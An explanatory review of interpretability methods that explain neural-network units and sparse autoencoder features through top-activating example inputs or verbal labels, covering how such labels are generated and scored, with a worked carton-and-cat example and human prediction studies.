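# Explaining Model Features with Example Inputs or Verbal Labels

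## Features, example inputs and verbal labels

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through successive layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They usually explain a number by showing real inputs on which it was high, or by giving a short description such as "legal clauses" or "dog faces". Language models write most of these descriptions by summarizing the high-scoring inputs, so a bad choice of inputs can produce a bad description.

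### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A *unit* is any quantity inside a network that gives one number per input, called its *activation*. The most familiar unit is the neuron, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define for language models as one of the intermediate dimensions of a feed-forward layer. They count a neuron as active when its value is positive. In an image network, the unit is often a channel, which is a filter applied at every position in the image. Averaging the filter's outputs over all positions gives the single number. In a language model, a unit has an activation at each token (a word or piece of a word), and a common choice is to use the highest as the activation for the whole excerpt.

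A *feature* is the property of the input that the unit responds to, such as grass or Arabic script. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) instead uses "feature" for the number and "concept" for the property.

Many neurons are hard to explain because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. This can work because any one input contains only a few of the features.

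A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that takes the list of activations $\mathbf{h}$ from one layer and rewrites it as a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. The coefficient $f_i \ge 0$ is the amount of that direction present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input. Each $f_i$ then serves as a new unit, called an SAE feature.

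Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons, obtaining between 512 and 131,072 new units per run. One of the units they examined closely responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which that unit is active. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the unit's responded to a mix of non-English languages. One author also rated units for interpretability without knowing which were neurons and which came from the SAE. Out of a maximum of 14, the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for SAE units.

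Researchers still dispute how useful SAEs are in practice. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that SAEs trained on identical data learn different units when the random seed changes, and that they do not consistently beat simpler methods on practical tasks. The dispute does not affect how researchers explain a unit. An SAE feature gives one number per input, as a neuron does, so the same procedures apply to both.

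### Collecting exemplars

An *exemplar* is a real input shown to explain a unit. The standard recipe has four steps.

1. Choose a *probing dataset*, a large collection of images or texts.
2. Run every item through the model and record the unit's activation.
3. Sort the items by activation.
4. Show the highest few, and mark the image region or the tokens that produced the activation.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, gave the result a formal definition as part of MILAN, their system for labelling the neurons of vision models. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $X$ is the set of possible inputs, then the exemplar set of the neuron is

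$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

for some threshold $\eta_i$. Their running example is a neuron in a network that classifies scenes. It activates on patches of grass near animals, and stays quiet on grass with no animals nearby. Only the first half of that description is visible in $E_i$, since the empty lawns fall below the threshold.

The full set, taken over every possible image patch, is far too large to use, so Hernandez and colleagues keep only the 15 images that activate the neuron most. In these images, they highlight the regions where the neuron's activation exceeds its 99th percentile. They concede that these regions do not fully describe what the neuron does in the network.

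Marking the region that activated the unit matters because a photograph contains much else. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the activation and crop away parts that contributed less than 1 percent of the largest contribution. For text, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, take excerpts of 32 tokens, put the active tokens in brackets and list their activation strengths underneath. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units, similarly highlights tokens, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It also shows a histogram of activations and the words that the unit makes more or less likely as the model's next output.

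The probing dataset limits which units can be explained this way. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 units, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15 percent of the units in a layer never activated, so they had no exemplars, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. When they used a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, the share that never activated fell to 1 percent.

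Researchers usually choose *top exemplars*, the inputs with the highest activations, but they also sample across the whole range. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single feature when one inspects only the top exemplars.

Two other kinds of example look similar on a screen but explain different things. A *nearest neighbour* is the stored input whose internal representation is closest to that of a new input. It helps to explain a single decision, such as a classifier's judgement that a photographed skin lesion is malignant, without reference to any particular unit. A *synthetic feature visualization* explains a unit, using an image that an optimisation procedure generates to make the unit's activation as high as possible. Dreyer and colleagues prefer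 real images, arguing that synthetic ones often fall outside the range of data on which the model trained.

### From exemplars to labels

A *label* is a word, phrase or sentence that states what a unit responds to. MILAN's labels began with people. Hernandez and colleagues took exemplar sets from about 20,000 units in seven vision models, showed each set to three paid annotators, and asked what the marked regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new neuron MILAN looks for the description $d$ that maximises

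$$\log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d)$$

The first term is high when a person would be likely to describe these exemplars as $d$. The second subtracts the general popularity of $d$, so that a specific description scores higher than one that fits almost any neuron. Subtracting it in full produced clumsy phrases, so the team gave it a weight of 0.2. The formula depends on the neuron only through $E_i$, so two neurons with the same exemplars get the same label, even if they respond differently to the rest of the data.

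Language models then replaced the annotators. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts, out of 60,000, in which the neuron activated most strongly on a single token. The paper acknowledges that a short phrase cannot capture complicated behaviour, and that a label built this way describes a correlation with the input and leaves out the neuron's later effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might count sentences.

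Later versions change the examples more than the idea. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples per unit: ten from the top of the activation range, two from each of twelve other intervals, five at random, and ten in which the tokens that activated the unit most strongly appeared in other contexts. Paulo and colleagues show Llama 3.1 70B 40 activating excerpts and instruct it to describe what they have in common. It produced a label beginning "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" from excerpts containing "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression". Their method costs about 200 dollars per million units. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the highest-activation contexts and GPT-4o-mini, while *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) used GPT-5 to name what a unit's top 15 texts share. Public directories now offer such labels, and *How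 Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests directory labels on the assumption that these are the ones practitioners will use.

The way exemplars are sampled affects the wording of labels, as we would expect if labels summarize exemplars. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top exemplars are concise and specific but miss much of what activates the unit more weakly. Sampling evenly across the range of activations can instead produce a label too broad to be very informative.

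The main families of labelling method are these:

- Annotation matching, as in the early method Network Dissection, compares the regions that activate a unit with regions people have already annotated, and assigns the best-fitting entry from a fixed list.
- In embedding matching, which Dreyer and colleagues use, a model trained on both images and text converts exemplars and candidate phrases into vectors, and the phrase closest to the exemplars' average becomes the label.
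- Generative labelling, to which MILAN and the OpenAI method belong, leaves the wording open.
- Contrastive labelling adds inputs that resemble the exemplars but activate the unit weakly; Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, apply it to single neurons.
- Agents such as those in *SAGE* (2025) and *From Input to Output* (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis, gather more evidence and revise it.
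- Output-based methods look at what the unit makes the model write.
- Activation verbalisers are language models trained to turn a list of activations directly into text.

The last two families do not need exemplars. Output-based labels can describe units that input-based labels describe badly. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a unit that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. The two kinds of label often differ without either being wrong. *From Input to Output* obtained reliable descriptions of both the inputs and the outputs for some units, and the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of them.

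Verbalisers are newer, and they describe a model's state on one input, whereas a label describes a unit across all inputs. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain activations in ordinary language, and these models matched or beat existing tools on tests of finding hidden model behaviour. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes the activations and a second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), versions built on three of Anthropic's Claude models recover roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, but that figure measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, not whether the descriptions are true. The descriptions are often wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they make verifiably false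 claims about the input, at a rate that further training does not reduce.

### Prediction, false belief and two senses of "spurious"

Viewers have to work out for themselves what a set of exemplars has in common. A label is already a generalisation, and someone who sees only the label cannot judge how well the evidence supported it. Labels are more practical for large numbers of units, because a person can search a million labels for the word "face" but cannot look through the exemplars for a million units.

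The choice between example inputs and verbal labels depends on which better helps a person predict how the unit will respond to a new input, and which is more likely to leave that person with a false belief about what the unit responds to. These two criteria can favor different forms. Someone who looks at the exemplars of the grass-near-animals neuron and concludes that it detects grass will predict its responses well on farm photographs but badly on photographs of golf courses. As a label, "grass" has high recall, because it covers the inputs that activate the neuron, but low precision, because it also covers many that do not.

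False beliefs of this sort often start with something the exemplars share by accident. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. Because cats often appear in cartons, many of the top exemplars show cats, and the neuron gets the label "cat". In the same way, a spiderweb neuron gets the label "spider". The cat is an *incidental shared attribute*, meaning that the exemplars share it but it does not cause the activation. Bouanani and colleagues call such attributes "spurious". The error is in the explanation, and the model may be working correctly.

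Other authors use "spurious" for a defect of the model. Hernandez and colleagues cite a model that classified an apple as an iPod because the apple had "iPod" written on it. To study this, they trained an image classifier on pictures of ten kinds of object, with the correct name printed in a corner of half the pictures. It scored 69.9 percent on ordinary test pictures and 58.8 percent when the printed names were random. The printed name is a *spurious model feature*, one the model relies on although it is not part of what the model should recognise. "Text" can still be an accurate label for a neuron in that classifier. Dreyer and colleagues use the word in this sense too when they sort a model's units into valid and spurious ones.

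The same pictures can fit either diagnosis. Suppose every top exemplar of a unit in a bird classifier shows a hummingbird at a feeder. The unit may respond to hummingbirds, with the feeder incidental, in which case the explanation needs improving. Or it may respond to feeders, in which case the model needs improving because it may have learned a shortcut. *Contrastive examples* can help distinguish these cases. Bouanani and colleagues find one by taking an exemplar and searching the probing dataset for the most similar input on which the unit's activation is below its average. If the search finds a feeder with no bird, the feeder alone is not enough to activate the unit. If it finds a hummingbird on a branch, the bird alone is not enough. If it finds both, the unit probably needs the bird and feeder together, like the neuron for grass near animals.

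## What strongly activating examples can and cannot establish

A set of top exemplars contains no inputs that failed to activate the unit, and few or none that activated it weakly. Many descriptions fit such a set, and one that is far too broad fits as well as the right one, because only an input that matches the broad description without activating the unit could count against it. In a well-known version of this problem from the theory of grammar learning, a learner who sees only correct sentences may guess a language that is too large, and no further correct sentence will reveal the mistake.

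In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) similarly argued that typical examples, or prototypes, are rarely enough to explain complex data, and that people also need "criticism", meaning examples of what the prototypes fail to capture.

### Nine cats in nine cartons

Some invented numbers show how easily the carton neuron described earlier could get the label "cat". Suppose a probing dataset holds 10,000 images, and the unit activates on the 100 that contain a carton and on no others. Of those 100 images, 90 also show a cat. A further 900 images show cats without cartons. A researcher draws nine of the carton images at random to serve as exemplars. The probability that all nine contain a cat is about

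$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

So in roughly two draws out of five, the viewer sees nine cats, and the label "cat" fits every exemplar. The label also fits 90 of the 100 activating images, so its recall is 0.90. But only 90 of the dataset's 990 cat images activate the unit, so the label's precision is about 0.09.

Showing more exemplars solves part of the problem. With 15 exemplars, the number MILAN uses, the chance of a cat in every picture falls to about 0.2, and a single carton without a cat is enough to prove that the unit does not need a cat. But no number of exemplars will include a cat without a carton, because those images do not activate the unit. The estimate of 0.2 also makes the generous assumption that exemplars are drawn at random. If the unit responds a little more strongly to open cartons, and cats appear more often in open cartons, the nine highest activations could easily all come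 from pictures with cats.

A careful viewer can do better by asking how likely the pictures would be under each hypothesis. If the unit responded to cats, its exemplars would be drawn from 990 cat pictures, only 90 of which contain cartons. The chance of a carton in all nine would be $(90/990)^9$, which is less than one in a billion, so the exemplars are very strong evidence against "cat". But the viewer has to notice the cartons and know how rare they are among the dataset's cat pictures, and a page of exemplars does not include that figure. The same reasoning can also mislead. If the unit needed both a cat and a carton, all nine pictures would be certain to show both, whereas under the true hypothesis the chance is only 0.39. The exemplars therefore favour the wrong answer, "cat in a carton", over the right one by a factor of about 2.6.

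Real units show a similar gap between exemplars and behaviour. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out that activating examples don't show where a unit fails to activate. A unit whose exemplars are all harmful requests may still miss many harmful requests. For each SAE feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating excerpts, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and measured the share of new texts that activated the feature. This share, which they call sensitivity, amounts to the precision of an ideal label, one exactly as broad as the exemplars.

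Of 1,347 units in Google's Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, most activated on more than half of the new texts written by GPT-4.1-mini. But 82 units (6 percent) activated on no more than half, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not seem to be the reason, because annotators who did not know where each text came from rated 79 percent of the non-activating texts "indistinguishable" from the exemplars, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the unit. The 6 percent figure applies to the more common and simpler units, since Tian and colleagues had already filtered out about four fifths of their original sample, including units with too few activating excerpts and units that stopped responding when the excerpt was shortened.

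### Four ways to score a label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put nearly all existing methods of checking a label into one framework. Each method compares two lists with one entry per input in the probing dataset. The list $a$ holds the unit's activations. The list $c$ holds the probability that the label fits each input, for example the fraction of human raters who think it does. A function $B$ turns both lists into zeros and ones. An activation becomes 1 if it is among the highest, say the top 5 percent, and an entry of $c$ becomes 1 if it is at least 0.5. Then

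$$\text{recall} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(c)\rVert_1}$$

The product $B(a)\cdot B(c)$ counts the inputs that both activate the unit and fit the label. The denominators count all the activating inputs and all the fitting inputs respectively. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the same overlap by the number of inputs that do either:

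$$\text{IoU} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1 + \lVert B(c)\rVert_1 - B(a)\cdot B(c)}$$

The correlation coefficient uses the original numbers instead of zeros and ones, so it takes account of how strongly the unit responds:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. (Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the unit as a detector for the label rather than the label as a predictor of the unit.)

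To show how the metrics differ, Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision. Only IoU gives "pet" the highest score without a tie. For the carton unit, "cat" has an IoU of 90/1,000, or 0.09, and its correlation with the unit is about 0.27 if the unit's activations are either on or off.

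### Why raters of top exemplars measure only recall

Perhaps the most common way to check a label with people is to show them the top exemplars and ask whether the label fits. The score is the fraction of activating inputs that fit the label, which Oikarinen and colleagues show is recall. Other inputs can't change this score, so raters aren't asked about them. Raters of the pet unit would see two dogs and a cat, and would have to agree that "animal" describes all three. Some might mark the label down as vague, but the pictures give no evidence that it is wrong.

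The main advantage of this procedure is its low cost. Precision, IoU and correlation all depend on inputs that do not activate the unit, and there are usually far more of those. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that measuring the correlation for one label on one unit would cost about 600 dollars if three raters judged every image in its dataset. Rater errors are a further problem when the feature is rare. The raters in that study were wrong 13 percent of the time. At that rate, a rater looking for cartons in the invented dataset would find 87 of the 100 real ones and wrongly mark almost 1,300 other images.

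Their remedy is to use a cheap automated model to estimate which images' labels and activations will most affect the correlation, show raters mainly those images, and then correct the calculation for the uneven sampling. This needs about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling, and a statistical method for combining the ratings reduces the number by another factor of five. The cost falls to 72 cents per label, so cost, the usual reason for measuring only recall, is now a fairly weak one.

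An easier way to estimate precision is to have a generative model produce inputs from the label, such as pictures of cats, and check whether they activate the unit. Used alone, this test has the opposite bias and favours labels that are too narrow, because nearly all the inputs generated from such labels activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining it with raters' judgements of top exemplars, which can be used to estimate recall.

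### Which metrics notice a wrong label

A metric is of little use if a wrong label scores as well as the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics for this by introducing errors into a unit's correct list $c$.

- In the *missing-labels test*, they change each 1 in the list to 0 with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
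- In the *extra-labels test*, they change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the list has about twice as many 1s. This imitates a label that is too general, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

The damaged list should score lower, by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if more than 90 percent of units show this drop on each test, for real units from eight settings in vision and language models and also for simulated units that match their labels perfectly.

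Five of the 18 metrics pass: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score and AUPRC. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The results for real units include:

| Metric | Detects missing labels | Detects extra labels | Passes |
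|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Most of the failures occur because units activate rarely. When a unit activates on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall detects the extra labels. As units become rarer, the failing metrics give increasingly similar scores to a perfect label and one that is twice too broad. Accuracy, for example, is the share of inputs on which label and unit agree. In the carton dataset, "cat" agrees with the unit on 91 percent of images because most images contain neither a cat nor a carton. A label that fits no image would agree on 99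 percent. SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so this weakness affects the units that researchers now label most.

The last row of the table matters because OpenAI scored its labels this way, as did Bricken and colleagues. Half of the test inputs are top exemplars and half are random. The random half should reveal labels that are too broad, but it seldom contains the inputs that would do so. Suppose the correct label fits one input in 1,000 and the proposed label fits two. A random sample of 25 inputs, the number Oikarinen and colleagues used, has only about a 2.5 percent chance of including one that the proposed label wrongly covers.

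The formula that MILAN uses to choose labels is a borderline case. It penalizes descriptions that are common in general, which guards against overly broad labels, and whether a version of the formula passes depends on how much weight it gives this penalty.

Passing these tests is necessary but does not prove that a metric is good. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also compared the metrics on units whose function they already knew, mostly the final units of classifiers, where each unit stands for one class. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, and recall scored 0.67. Recall again did much worse than the metrics that pass the two tests, though units in the middle of a network may behave differently.

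### Whether a feature must be expressible in words

The argument so far counts against labels that come from exemplars alone, but the exemplars themselves may still explain a unit at least as well as a label does. They are real data, and showing them requires no vocabulary. A unit in a vision model may respond to a graphical pattern that has no name, and people can often recognise a new instance of a pattern they can't describe. Oikarinen and colleagues, who work mainly on verbal labels, doubt that every unit has a single correct description, partly because of such patterns.

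In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) question the assumption that an interpretable unit must have a meaning "succinctly expressible in words". They propose that a unit is interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples without producing an explanation. They also point out that a label can score poorly either because the unit has no coherent meaning or because the labelling model was given too few examples, the wrong kind of examples, or a poor prompt. Judging the examples directly removes the labelling model from the measurement.

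Tian and colleagues found some evidence for this complaint while designing their method. When they added automated labels to the exemplars in GPT-4.1-mini's prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the unit than with the exemplars alone. From reading samples, they suspect that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. The experiment was preliminary, and they give no figures for it.

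A person can tell examples apart for the wrong reason, which is a weakness in the definition Paulo and Belrose propose. Their 2025 preprint, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, also required the person to understand the unit's meaning "intuitively". The published version requires only that the person can tell examples apart, which is easier to measure but less demanding.

The carton unit shows that a person can do well on a test of interpretability while being wrong about what the unit responds to. Suppose someone looks at the exemplars and wrongly concludes that the unit responds to cats. This person then sees four random carton images and one random image without a carton, and has to pick the one that does not activate the unit. (People did far better than chance on a task of this form when Paulo and Belrose tried it with text.) The person looks for a picture with no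 cat, and guesses if several have none. With the invented numbers, the answer will be right about 76 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for pure guessing, so the unit counts as interpretable. If the odd image out always shows a cat without a carton, the same person is right only 13 percent of the time. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of non-activating examples, which is why contrastive ones are of interest.

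### What a label adds

A label like "this unit responds to cats" makes a general claim. It implies that the next cat will activate the unit, which anyone with access to the model can check. Nine pictures imply nothing specific about a tenth, and two viewers may generalise from them differently. Unless someone asks the viewers, their interpretations go unrecorded.

The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues can also be used to test exemplars. A person who has studied the exemplars judges whether each new input resembles them, and those judgements form a list $c$ that any of the metrics can score. This tests one particular person's reading of the exemplars, whereas a label can be tested once for all its readers, at least where the wording is clear enough for them to agree on what fits.

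*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a hypothesis and grades the evidence for it. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen inputs, both activating and non-activating. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples, contrastive examples (which the paper calls hard negatives), and a label that distinguishes the unit from similar units. By this standard, the evidence for a label is still weak if it was written from top activating examples and its raters saw only such examples, however many of them approve it.

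Such labels can be too broad or too narrow. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automated labels tend to be too broad, and that sentences similar to activating ones are better at exposing the error. The crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues found signs of the opposite problem. Labels for vision neurons from two methods that use large language models had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the neurons' activations. A simpler method, which picks a label from a fixed list but takes the whole activation range into account, reached 0.19. They suggest that the language models focus on the highest activations and write labels too specific to cover the rest. The two findings are compatible, because a labeller who sees only strongly activating inputs may miss part of what the unit responds to, and also has no non-activating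 inputs to show what the label should exclude.

Researchers can test a verbal label because it indicates what kind of counterexample to look for. For example, researchers have called some SAE features "reasoning features" because they are more active on text in which a model reasons. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to refute such labels by inserting individual tokens into texts and by having a language model search for counterexamples. The version published at ICML 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that in the settings studied, SAEs can favour simple cues that accompany reasoning. A set of reasoning texts would not have revealed this, because it would have looked just as convincing whether the features responded to the reasoning or to the cues.

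Even a true label may not identify a single feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features from two language models, all labeled by human experts. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. McCann calculates that knowing a feature's label still leaves the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

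The overlap would probably be smaller in a more varied collection, since nearly all the most common labels here concern singular and plural. McCann expects automated labels to overlap at least as often, but did not test any. The usual ways of scoring a label would not reveal the problem for either kind, because they compare the label with one unit at a time. McCann proposes taking two units with similar activations, finding texts that activate one and not the other, and asking whether the label helps a judge match each text to its unit. If both units are labeled "plural nouns", the judge can only guess. The experts' notes on the "plural nouns" units record differences that the label omits, such as activation in algebra or in several languages, and a reader could see many of them in the exemplars.

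## Experiments in which people predict activations from examples

One way to find out what exemplars tell people about a unit is to have people predict its activations on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement it brings to such predictions:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

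The subtraction is there because people may do better than chance without an explanation, for example if the images that activate a unit are more colourful than the rest.

### A choice between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well people predict the activations of units in the middle of an image network. It used a *two-alternative forced choice*, a standard design in the psychology of perception. Each trial concerns one unit. One side of the screen shows reference images that activate the unit strongly, usually nine, and the other side usually shows nine that activate it least. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly, rates their confidence from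 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. There is no time limit, and random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

The task requires no technical knowledge. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the references were a computer program's "favorite" and "non-favorite" images, and asked which of the new photographs would be another favorite.

The units were channels of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. To find the most that reference images could achieve, Borowski and colleagues chose the two photographs to differ as much as possible in activation. With nine references of each kind, the strongly activating photograph always ranked among the top 110 in a set of 50,000, and the other ranked among the bottom 20.

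The study focused on synthetic feature visualizations and included real images only as a baseline. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 92 percent of the time with real references, 82 percent with synthetic ones, and close to chance with none. By the survey's definition, the utility of the real images was therefore about 0.4 and that of the synthetic images about 0.3. Participants were also more confident with real images and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average.

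A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number and kind of references. The results for the two experiments include:

| References shown | Participants | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, first experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongly activating | 23 | 73% | 64% |

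(The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 65 percent.) Accuracy with real images barely changed between the experiments, while accuracy with synthetic images fell by ten points, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Some publications present a unit with a single exemplar, which is much less informative than a full set.

Real references might seem to have an unfair advantage, since the test photographs are real too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on real inputs, which is a good reason to prefer real images as explanations. But some of the advantage may come from backgrounds and other incidental details that real references share with the test photographs. Synthetic images also did badly in a related study, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, in which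 participants had to match five sets of exemplars to them.

The second experiment found no significant difference in performance between 10 people who knew about image networks and 13 who did not (p = 0.44). Groups this small could hide a moderate difference, but lay people can clearly do the task. It also made little difference whether researchers had hand-picked the units for being easy to interpret or had drawn them at random.

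The weakly activating references were important. Some participants said that if they could recognise the photograph that did not activate the unit, they chose the other one. A person can therefore answer correctly while knowing only what lowers the unit's activation. Borowski and colleagues recorded activations just before the network replaces negative values with zero, so some of this knowledge may concern differences that never reach later layers.

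### How a wrong belief can score 90 percent

These results show that people can match new extreme images to old ones, but not that they know which property of the images matters. Someone who wrongly believes the invented carton unit responds to cats would also do well on this task.

In the invented dataset, the new photograph that activates the unit has a 0.9 chance of showing a cat. The other photograph, drawn from the 9,900 images without cartons, has a chance of about 0.09, because 900 of those images show cats. The participant who believes in cats picks the photograph with the cat, and guesses if both or neither have one. The probability of a correct answer is

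$$0.9 \times 0.91 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.09 + 0.1 \times 0.91) \approx 0.90$$

This is about as well as the real participants did with real references. Their scores are therefore no evidence that they were right about the units, though they may have been. Feedback would not have helped much, because participants saw each unit only once or a few times, and someone who thought a unit responded to cats would usually be told they had chosen correctly.

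As in the earlier example with five pictures, the result depends on the image that does not activate the unit. If that image always shows a cat without a carton, the participant who thinks the unit responds to cats scores 45 percent, slightly worse than guessing, while one who has noticed the cartons still scores 100 percent. Test images from the bottom of the activation range seldom provide this contrast, because they usually differ from the exemplars in almost every way.

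Borowski and colleagues interviewed participants about their general strategies but did not ask what they thought each unit responded to. Participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. When the researchers reviewed the trials for each unit, they found that the easy units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, such as dogs as opposed to people. The difficult units had reference images that were varied or had no common theme matching a human concept. The researchers were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and could not explain why this happened.

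To examine the cause of an activation more directly, the same group later had people predict how covering part of an image would change the activation (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

### Nine models and 767 units

InceptionV1 dates from the mid-2010s, and better classifiers might have units that are easier to understand. A model with more units has less need to pack several features into a single unit. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, possibly because they rely on features that people recognise.

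In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested these hopes with the same task. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images, and others were first trained on 400 million. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. The main analysis uses the 76,000 responses that passed all quality checks, with about 30 people judging each unit.

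With real images as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. They were no more accurate on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and slightly less accurate on the most recent designs. Synthetic images were again less helpful wherever the researchers tested them, even for a model trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs, which had been expected to produce clearer synthetic images. The results show that the advantage of real images extends well beyond one network and a few dozen participants in a laboratory, although this is not an independent replication because Zimmermann and Brendel had both worked on the earlier study.

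The differences between units were much larger than those between models. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict which units people would find easy. They considered how rarely a unit activated and how concentrated its activation was within the image, but neither was meaningfully related to people's accuracy.

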